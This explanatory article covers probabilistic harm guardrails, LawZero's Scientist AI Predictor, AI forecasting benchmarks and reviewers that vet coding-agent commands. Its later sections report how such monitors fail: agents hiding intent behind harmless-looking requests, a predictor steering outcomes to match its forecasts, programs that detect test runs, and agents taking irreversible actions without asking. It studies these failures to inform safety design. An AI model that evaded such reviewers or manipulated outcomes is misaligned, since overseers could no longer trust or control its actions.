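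Bengio and colleagues tested the limits on an imaginary gambling machine with ten arms, a standard problem called a bandit. Each arm has a visible pattern of ten zeros and ones, and the machine has a hidden pattern of the same length. The average reward for pulling an arm is the number of places where both patterns have a one, and each reward also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

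The game lasts up to 25 steps, but it ends early if a single reward exceeds a certain level, which makes the machine explode. The agent prefers arms with high expected rewards, which are also the most likely to cause an explosion, just as a company's most profitable plan may be its most dangerous.

The agent starts by giving equal probability to each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible hidden patterns. Before each step, a guardrail removes every arm whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a threshold. If no arm is left, the game ends. Bengio and colleagues compared four guardrails over 10,000 games.

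| Guardrail | Estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Uses the true hidden pattern | Almost no explosions at low thresholds |
| Average | Averages over all patterns | No explosions at low thresholds, but many at higher ones |
| Independent-data limit | Uses the pattern with the largest posterior × harm | Very cautious |
| α limit | Uses the worst pattern among those kept | Depends strongly on α |

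The last guardrail rejected almost every arm when α was close to 0, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few arms and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values gave results similar to the average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The independent-data limit was about as cautious as a low α, although the conditions for its proof did not hold in this game.

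A calculation shows why a low α is so restrictive. Suppose the machine explodes above a reward of 5, and an arm has five ones in its pattern. Averaged over all hidden patterns, the first pull has about a 5% chance of an explosion. But the chance is 50% if the hidden pattern also has ones in those five places, as one pattern in 32 does. A guardrail that keeps every pattern uses 50% as its estimate of the chance of harm.

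For a 95% guarantee in this game, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The theorem guarantees nothing if α is above about 0.001. When α was large, the limit was correct much more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was because of the safer arms, for which an overestimate matters less. For arms whose true chance of causing an explosion was 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

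Even with the cheating guardrail, many games ended in an explosion when the threshold was 10%. If each of 25 steps has a 10% risk of an explosion, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93%. The threshold for a single action therefore has to be much lower than the total risk people will accept.

### Harm and recorded harm

The evidence for the theories comes from records of harm, which can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in what the harm variable means. In one, it is "yes" when harm has occurred, and in the other, it is "yes" when somebody or something has recorded harm. While the recording system works, every observation supports both theories equally, so more data can't show which is right. If the system fails, the data support the second theory, which is wrong.

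In the example of the chemical that coats the lake's oxygen sensor, suppose each theory starts with a posterior of 50%. The real-harm theory gives a 90% chance that treatment will kill the fish, and the recorded-harm theory gives a 2% chance that the sensor will show the harm. A guardrail that keeps both theories uses the 90% estimate and blocks the treatment.

If the authority treats the lake anyway, the fish may die while the sensor reports healthy water. That report had a probability of 10% under the real-harm theory and 98% under its rival, so the posterior of the real-harm theory falls to about 9%. A second such incident lowers it to about 1%, and a guardrail with an α of 0.05 then drops the theory. From then on, the guardrail allows any treatment that also disables the sensor.

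This kind of guardrail therefore has to prevent the first failure of the records. Bengio and colleagues show that as α approaches 0, the probability that both theories stay in the set until that failure approaches 1. If the true theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, an agent can avoid ever doing it. But a very low α also keeps many other pessimistic theories in the set, which causes the overcaution seen in the bandit experiment.

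### The risk of doing nothing

A limit on the probability of harm can also block an action that makes people safer. In the earlier table, the tap water has a 20% chance of being unsafe if the authority does nothing and an 8% chance if it treats the lake. A guardrail with a 5% threshold would reject the treatment and leave the town with the 20% risk.

An impact query avoids this by comparing the action with a baseline. The α method can put an upper limit on the increase in risk, as long as the baseline risk is subtracted within each theory. Suppose the bloom's own poison also collects in the lake bed, so that the risk for the untreated lake is 1%, 2% and 35% under the three theories. With treatment, the risks are 1%, 5% and 40%, so the increases are 0, 3 and 5 points. If the guardrail keeps all three theories, the cautious limit on the increase is 5 points, even though the limit on the risk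 itself is 40%. The same theorem applies, because if the true theory is in the set, the largest increase can't be smaller than the true increase.

### The Scientist AI Predictor

The Scientist AI is a design for a system that would estimate harm relative to a baseline for almost any question in ordinary language. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing it. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. In their 2026 paper on the design, Bengio and colleagues aim for the Predictor to approximate the posterior probability given a fixed set of data.

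The design strictly separates facts from reports of what people have said. Only direct measurements, proven statements and the output of programs count as facts. The system stores everything else with its source and date. For each reported claim, a component called the Explainer has to consider whether the claim is true and what else might explain why somebody made it.

If an angler, a newspaper and a regulator all report dead fish, a single fact, that the fish died, could explain all three reports. Otherwise each report would need its own explanation, so the posterior should favour that fact. The evidence is weaker if the newspaper only copied the angler, and information about sources and dates helps the Predictor allow for this. The Explainer can also suggest intermediate statements, such as "the oxygen level fell on Tuesday", and the Predictor estimates the probability of each.

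The training must ignore the effects of the Predictor's answers, a condition Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. Otherwise the Predictor could gain by steering events to match its forecasts. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a World Cup footballer who forecasts a defeat and then loses on purpose. Developers therefore must not reward a Predictor, or choose between versions of it, based on what happens after people use its answers. They can add those events to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

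The Predictor can still estimate what its answers would cause, but its training never favours one result over another. Formally, swapping futures that were equally likely beforehand must leave the training unchanged. In one example from Bengio and colleagues, a number moves up or down at each step, and the published forecast influences its direction. A Predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number towards +10 from every starting point, because it would have to pull equally towards −10. It could still hold the number at 0, since swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

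Bengio and colleagues also prove that overconfident answers become rare with enough training. For example, the Predictor should seldom give a harm a probability below 5% when the posterior gives it more than 10%. The proof assumes that the Predictor's answers approach the posterior for the kinds of question people ask. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that people could therefore trust the system when it is confident, since it might withhold knowledge but would not lie. Rare errors still matter if a program searches for plans with a low estimated probability of harm, because it may find plans whose harm the Predictor underestimates.

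### Naming the harm in ordinary words

In the Scientist AI, designers would specify what counts as harm for the guardrail by describing a harmful event in ordinary language. The posterior would assign probabilities to the different things they might have meant.

Suppose they write "serious damage to the lake's wildlife". This could mean that most of the fish die, which has a 2% probability after treatment, or that any native species disappears, which has a 30% probability. If there is a 70% chance that they meant the first, the average probability of harm is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 30% = 10.4%. A guardrail that used only the first reading would estimate 2%.

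This is much easier than listing millions of variables, and people can make the description as broad as they like. For example, they could name "a change that most residents would regard as a disaster", which includes disasters that nobody at the authority has thought of. But the broader the description, the more the answer depends on the oracle's judgment of what residents care about. Such a description also reduces every effect to a yes or no, so the authority would learn the probability of a disaster but not what kind.

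Bengio and colleagues accept that choosing which event to treat as harmful is a very difficult moral question. They say that a description of this event that held up against a system actively trying to get around it would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect description is good enough for their purpose because they use it only in the guardrail and the safety analysis, never as a training goal.

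### Comparing an answer with silence

Before the Scientist AI releases an answer, the guardrail estimates the probability of the harmful event if the system gives the answer and if it gives none. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, and a 30% chance that telling the user this would cause a harm the designers have named. The system therefore returns "noprediction" instead of a number.

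LawZero describes this check in terms of probabilities, but the paper uses log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* are

logit(*p*) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

and the system withholds its answer if

logit *P*(harm | answer) − logit *P*(harm | no answer)

reaches a threshold. The choice of scale makes a large difference.

| Risk without an answer | Risk with an answer | Rise in percentage points | Rise in log-odds |
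|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0009 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 5% | 4 | 1.65 |
| 10% | 25% | 15 | 1.10 |

With a threshold of 2, the system would withhold the first answer and release the other two. If the harm is an accident that kills 1,000 people, the first answer adds 0.009 expected deaths, the second adds 40 and the third adds 150. The third answer gets the lowest score. Its figures are the same as those for a large fish die-off with and without treatment.

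A test based on log-odds can detect an answer that multiplies the risk of a very rare catastrophe, which a test based on percentage points would miss. Log-odds are less suitable for comparing common harms with rare ones. Bengio and colleagues also set a floor for the probabilities, mainly to avoid infinite values. If the floor is 1 in 10,000, both risks in the first row count as 1 in 10,000, so the measured rise is zero. The floor can therefore determine whether the test detects rare catastrophes. An authority could reduce these problems by applying one limit to log-odds and another to percentage points.

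The comparison also assumes that silence is the cautious option. If residents are about to drink poisoned water, withholding a warning could be the system's most dangerous option. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis, and that a guardrail for actions needs a safe default action instead of silence.

Small increases can also add up. If ten answers each raise the log-odds by 0.5, each one stays below a threshold of 2. Together they could raise the log-odds by 5, which would increase a risk from 0.1% to about 13%. The design therefore needs a limit on the total increase across all answers as well as on each one. Bengio and colleagues assume that the ideal posterior would stay within this total limit, but they leave open how to divide it among individual answers.

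### A theorem with two factors

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even with its guardrail, it would raise the log-odds of the harmful event above that total limit. Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces one:

*P*(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

Randomly initialised Predictors are sorted into groups by how far their answers are from the posterior, as measured by the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share within a group. If at most one in a billion Predictors in each group is dangerous and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

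The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether the two factors are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users, which would require its guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each user. If each misjudgment has an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 is 10^−20,000.

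They give this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But neural networks reuse the same internal features for many questions, so one flaw could affect all 10,000 judgments. If one Predictor in 10,000 had such a flaw, *R* would be around 1 in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues recognise that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if harmful errors barely affect the training objective.

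They argue that *C* is small because no training signal rewards harm. Training could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident if they shared some feature that it selects for. Nobody can currently calculate either factor directly. Researchers could disprove a claim that *R* is tiny by finding many dangerous Predictors in one group, but finding none would not prove it.

A simpler result holds even if *C* is large. With enough computation, the Predictor's answers approach the posterior, so the system is eventually as safe as a guardrail based on the posterior. But this result doesn't guarantee safety when the Predictor is still imperfect partway through training, which is the case the main theorem addresses.

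### Limits and outside criticism

The theorem covers only the danger that the Predictor develops goals of its own. It doesn't cover people misusing honest answers, mistakes due to too little data or computing power, or systems in which several Predictors interact. It also measures harm by the posterior, not by what will happen. If the data contain nothing to suggest that the chemical collects in the lake bed, a Predictor that gives the harm a very low probability counts as safe. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee", and proposes experiments to test those assumptions.

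Outside critics have mostly questioned whether the idea would work in practice and arrive in time. In an April 2026 interview with Bengio, Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the organisation 80,000 Hours, said critics doubt that the design would be as technically solid in practice as in theory. They also fear that it will come too late to matter, because other systems are advancing so fast and cost so much to match.

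Bengio suggested that the design might be more capable than present models. Wiblin questioned this, since companies would presumably be investing in the design if it were. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics and that competition kept companies focused on small changes to their current methods. He has since published it, but that doesn't settle whether the design can compete.

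Money is another obstacle. According to Wiblin, LawZero had raised about $35 million, but training a model of the largest size from scratch would cost billions. The paper's safety case requires training from scratch because a Predictor that starts as an ordinary language model may already have learned to imitate people's goals. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the honest AI as something researchers were building. BGR, a technology news site, pointed out that even a working guardrail would help only if AI companies chose to use it.

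Bengio told Wiblin that he also wants to turn the Predictor into an agent. The agent would choose actions by asking the Predictor how likely each one is to achieve a user's goal without violating a safety goal. This might make the design more attractive to companies, but it would bring back the danger of a program that searches for plans whose harm the oracle underestimates. The published theorem doesn't cover such an agent.

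## Why the query is considered unrealistic, and how far present systems get

The Scientist AI is still a design, and no existing system can take any proposed action and report how much it would change the world. The case that such a query is unrealistic has four premises:

1. No formal measure captures what people mean by impact.
2. No system can predict the variables that matter causally and with calibrated confidence. (Confidence is calibrated if, for example, a quarter of the events that a system rates at 25% happen.)
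3. No method ensures that a system reports what it knows.
4. Nobody can check the answer, because only one of the two worlds ever happens.

The oracle's answer could be misleading because the impact measure is poor, the prediction is wrong or the report is dishonest. Without a way to check the answer, these faults can go unnoticed. All four problems plausibly apply to an open-ended question about everything an action might change, but some no longer apply to narrower questions.

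### Where the premises come from

Doubts about a formal measure of impact date from the first work on reduced impact. Armstrong called the worked example in his *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* "non-realistic". One commenter was losing hope of finding "a workable, broadly-effective definition" of difference simpler than a model of what people want, but still put the chance above 20%. Ten years later, Naiff and Goel regarded the existing formal measures as illustrations.

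Armstrong's example also assumed an AI that understood physics and could cope with a change of theory. Greaves doubted in 2016 that anybody could weigh an action's distant effects. Good Judgment, a company whose human "superforecasters" have exceptional records, raises a more practical doubt in *Not So Fast*. In its work for clients, it had not found that language models equalled these forecasters, though it acknowledged that its sample was small.

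Christiano, Cotra and Xu presented honest reporting as an unsolved problem in 2021. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a program that checks what OpenAI's coding agent is about to do. They warn that the program "should not be understood as a mechanism for protecting against model scheming", because a model that hides its intent can make a request that looks harmless.

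The problem that we can't observe what would have happened otherwise comes from statistics, where Paul Holland named it the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 how it affects forecasts that guide decisions.

### What a formal measure leaves open

Recent work has clarified the problem of definition but not solved it. Chen's charge for the risk of each action has a definite value only after people choose five things, including the safe default, the risk measure and the set of possible models of the environment. Other ways of dividing the same risk among actions are also admissible.

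Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that AI systems often fail at open-ended tasks because they pursue a visible objective when they should have followed a different one. In their view, estimating each objective more accurately doesn't solve this, because some objectives should not be traded against others. In the lake example, a measure that subtracted losses from gains could give a low impact score to a plan that cleared the water for 10,000 swimmers but poisoned one family's well. The paper presents an argument, not an experiment, but it explains why an exact formula can still measure the wrong thing.

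For a narrow query, people can avoid much of this by choosing the variables themselves. They then need a system that can predict those variables.

### Forecasting contests

AI forecasting has improved greatly since 2025. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

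| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of 0 would mean the teams did equally well. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The near-tie applies only to the best bots, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

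Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July 2026, from a separate benchmark that includes questions from prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen. The forecasters received the current market price with these questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had scored worse than the price they were given. None had clearly beaten it, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. A program could therefore do well on those questions by copying the price.

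No market has a price for the effect of an untried chemical on one lake. In contest questions, somebody has also already chosen the event and written down how to judge it, so the forecaster doesn't have to discover which effects matter. The answers arrive quickly too. Metaculus, which runs the contests Wilson analysed, scored 297 questions in spring 2026, all about events between January and May. A forecast about the lake bed 20 years from now couldn't be scored until the 2040s.

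The largest difference is that most contest questions are about what will happen, not what an action would change. Suppose a region picks 80% of its lakes at random and treats them with a chemical. Treated lakes clear 90% of the time and untreated ones 40% of the time, so 80% of all lakes clear. A bot that gives every lake an 80% chance of clearing, before the region picks which to treat, is perfectly calibrated. But it would give the same forecast if it modeled the chemical as having no effect, when treatment actually raises a lake's chance of clearing by 50 percentage points.

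These contests therefore show that AI can make calibrated forecasts about ordinary events a few months ahead. They give much less evidence about whether it can predict the effect of an intervention.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Randomised trials provide better evidence because they measure what an intervention changed. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models researchers' registered trial plans and asked how large the effects would be. The results came out after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. The models' forecasts had small errors across 3,068 effects from 39 papers.

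This is the closest existing test of an impact query. A registered plan typically names the intervention, the comparison group, the outcomes and the time of measurement, which are most of the inputs a query needs. But the researchers had chosen those outcomes, so the test doesn't show whether a model would notice a side effect that nobody planned to measure. The 3,068 effects also aren't independent. Each paper supplied about 79 on average, so a model that misunderstood one trial could make dozens of related errors. Small errors are also easier to achieve when most effects are small, since even a forecast of no effect would do quite well.

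*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) concerns two field trials that raised Covid-19 vaccination rates. One randomized groups of people in rural Ghana, and the other randomized individuals in Sweden. The interventions ranged from information to cash payments. The study tests models as released, models trained further on related trials and surveys, and models trained on a small pilot of the same trial. It scores predictions for individuals separately from predictions of the intervention's effect.

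If 70% of people get vaccinated without a payment and 75% with one, a model that knows people's ages and past choices might predict 85% of individuals correctly and still miss the effect of the payment. According to the study, models can also recover an experiment's main effects but exaggerate their size, and average accuracy across many studies gives little guidance on whether they do.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, found a similar pattern in three foreign-policy experiments on individuals and groups. Simulated participants responded to the treatments in the same direction as people did, but the size of the simulated effects could be wrong. Zhu and colleagues recommend using simulations to identify treatments worth testing on real groups.

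Knowing the direction of an effect is often not enough to make a decision. The standard dose raises the risk of a large fish die-off by 15 percentage points. If a model estimated the rise at 30 points, an authority willing to accept 20 would wrongly reject the treatment. If the model always doubled such effects, the authority could halve the model's estimates, but it would need results from similar treatments to discover the pattern, and a new kind of treatment has none.

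Predictions can also make a real trial more informative. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) describes a method that uses model predictions to account for differences between participants. The estimated treatment effect stays unbiased even if the model is wrong, because the comparison is still between randomly assigned groups.

Suppose a region treats 20 lakes and leaves 20 untreated, and oxygen levels typically vary between lakes by 2 milligrams per litre. The estimated effect of treatment then has a standard error of about 0.63. If an oracle predicts each lake's oxygen level from earlier data, people can subtract the predictions from the measurements. If this reduces the unexplained variation to 1 milligram per litre, the standard error falls to 0.32, as if the region had used four times as many lakes. People don't have to trust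 the oracle here, but they do have to treat some of the lakes.

### Reviewing an agent's actions before they run

A narrow kind of impact query is already in everyday use. Coding agents write software and run commands on a user's computer, where they can delete files, leak passwords or change live databases. Before a risky command runs, a separate reviewer, usually another language model, decides whether to allow it. It has to judge what the command would do and whether the user authorised that.

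Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such reviewer. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. This makes the agent's honesty less important, although the reviewer's judgment still has to be reliable. The reviewer allowed 17% of dangerous actions from real sessions and blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

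Suppose one in every 1,000 actions is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, a reviewer with these rates would block about 400 harmless ones and 83 of the 100 dangerous ones, and the other 17 dangerous ones would run.

Later tests compared the reviewer with people. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the agent's ordinary requests. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and the reviewer blocked 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell with repetition, to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

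In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote deliberately ambiguous requests, such as asking an agent to cancel "stale" jobs when similar jobs belonged to other people. Of the 142 unsafe actions the agent attempted, 115 went ahead.

| Test | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|
| Real cases, Anthropic | 17% |
| Clearly dangerous commands, Anthropic | 11% |
| Artificial attacks after improvements, Anthropic | 7% |
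| Artificial cases of overeagerness, Trębacz and colleagues | 9.7% |
| Ambiguous requests, Ji and colleagues | 81% |

Ji and colleagues stress that their figure isn't comparable with the 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. Some of the failure also arose because the reviewer didn't examine edits to files inside the project, so the agent could cancel somebody else's job by deleting it from a list. But the reviewer still allowed 70% of the unsafe actions it did examine.

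Many of these errors are about what the user wanted, not what the command would do. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A request to "clean up", for example, might or might not permit a deletion. Defining which changes count is therefore difficult even on a single computer.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The paid testers did poorly, but they were working through a long series of routine requests in a test environment. An engineer checking one change to a waterworks' controls has more reason to read it carefully.

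### Knowing what a tool does

Some agent software relies on labels that describe what each tool can do, which works only if the labels are accurate. For example, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent always asks for approval before it uses an app's tool labelled destructive.

*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) studied whether small language models take these effects into account. It sorted tools into four kinds: those that only calculate, those that read information, those that make correctable changes, and those that do something irreversible. Sending an email is irreversible because nobody can make the recipient forget it. In one set of tests, an untrained model deleted or sent things 94 times without asking.

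Further training raised that model's success rate from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task and from 74% to 83% in an online shop with unfamiliar tools. But its habit of asking before irreversible actions only partly carried over to the shop, because the habit was tied to particular tool names. Larger models make related mistakes. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 study by Li in which frontier agents repeated an action in 56% to 74% of cases where they couldn't yet tell whether the first attempt had worked. Repeating a payment in that situation can charge the user twice.

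A command's effect can also depend on files that the reviewer hasn't read. The same "clean" command might delete temporary files in one project and the entire source code in another. Caper, a system that Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, designed for this problem, finds out by running the command:

1. It saves a snapshot of the sealed environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with network access switched off.
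3. It records which files changed, which protected files the command read, and which network connections it attempted.
4. A language model compares this record with the user's request.
5. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In one test, a command that was supposed to update a database also deleted three tables. The record showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update.

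Wu and colleagues also compared observed effects with predicted ones. They used 102 tasks in which a tool did hidden damage and 102 safe copies with the same request and command. The same language model made the decision in every version below.

| Information given to the model | Harmful outcomes | Safe copies blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
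| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Prediction prevented harm in only about four more tasks than observation did, and it left the model so uncertain that it also blocked most of the harmless commands. An oracle that gave the water authority similar warnings would be safe but not very useful, because the authority couldn't tell the dangerous plans from the others.

Caper largely removes the problem of the unseen world, because the snapshot preserves the baseline and the test run shows the effect of the action. This works only for effects that stay inside the sealed environment. Caper switches off the network because it can't take back a password that a command has already sent to a stranger. It also records only one run, and a malicious program could detect the test and run harmlessly, or delay its damage until long after the test.

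### Four queries, from easiest to hardest

How realistic an impact query is depends mainly on whether people can define the outcome in advance and observe both worlds.

| Query | Example | Can a system answer it now? | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fully specified mathematical model | How much of the chemical will be left after 30 days, according to these equations? | Yes | Only the cost of computing very large models |
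| A reversible computer action | Which files will this command change? | Yes, in a sealed copy | Unclear permission, and effects outside the copy |
| One measurable outcome of a familiar policy | How much less water will residents use if they get a standard notice? | Partly | Calibrated prediction of the size of the effect |
| The open-ended impact of a new technology | What will change if we release an engineered microbe that eats algae? | No | All four premises |

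None of the premises applies to the mathematical query, because the equations define the outcome and people can check the calculation.

For the computer command, reviewers can do a test run in a sealed copy of the system and compare the files before and after, so they don't have to rely on a prediction or the agent's account. They still have to decide which changes the user wanted. If a command affects other computers or people, the sealed copy doesn't show all its effects, and reviewers have to predict the rest.

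The authority doesn't need a general measure of impact for the water-saving notice, because it has already chosen the outcome to measure. Language models can probably predict whether the notice will reduce water use and roughly by how much, though experiments suggest that the predicted size could be well off. The authority can check the forecast by sending the notice to randomly chosen streets and comparing their meter readings with those of the other streets. If it scores the oracle's forecasts this way for many notices, it can also learn how far to trust the next one. False answers would get poor scores whether they came from dishonesty or ignorance, so the authority wouldn't need to know which.

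The microbe case lacks most of these advantages. Nobody has a full list of what the microbe might affect, and there are few similar releases to learn from. A test in a sealed tank could show whether it kills fish within a month, but not what happens after it spreads, evolves or changes how farmers use fertiliser. In a trial on randomly chosen lakes, birds might carry the microbe to the untreated lakes and ruin the comparison. If the release turned out badly, people couldn't undo it.

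Better forecasting would help with only part of this problem. Even an excellent record of predicting fish, water use and other measurable outcomes would not show whether the oracle reports what it knows about the microbe or, like the human simulator, what people would believe.
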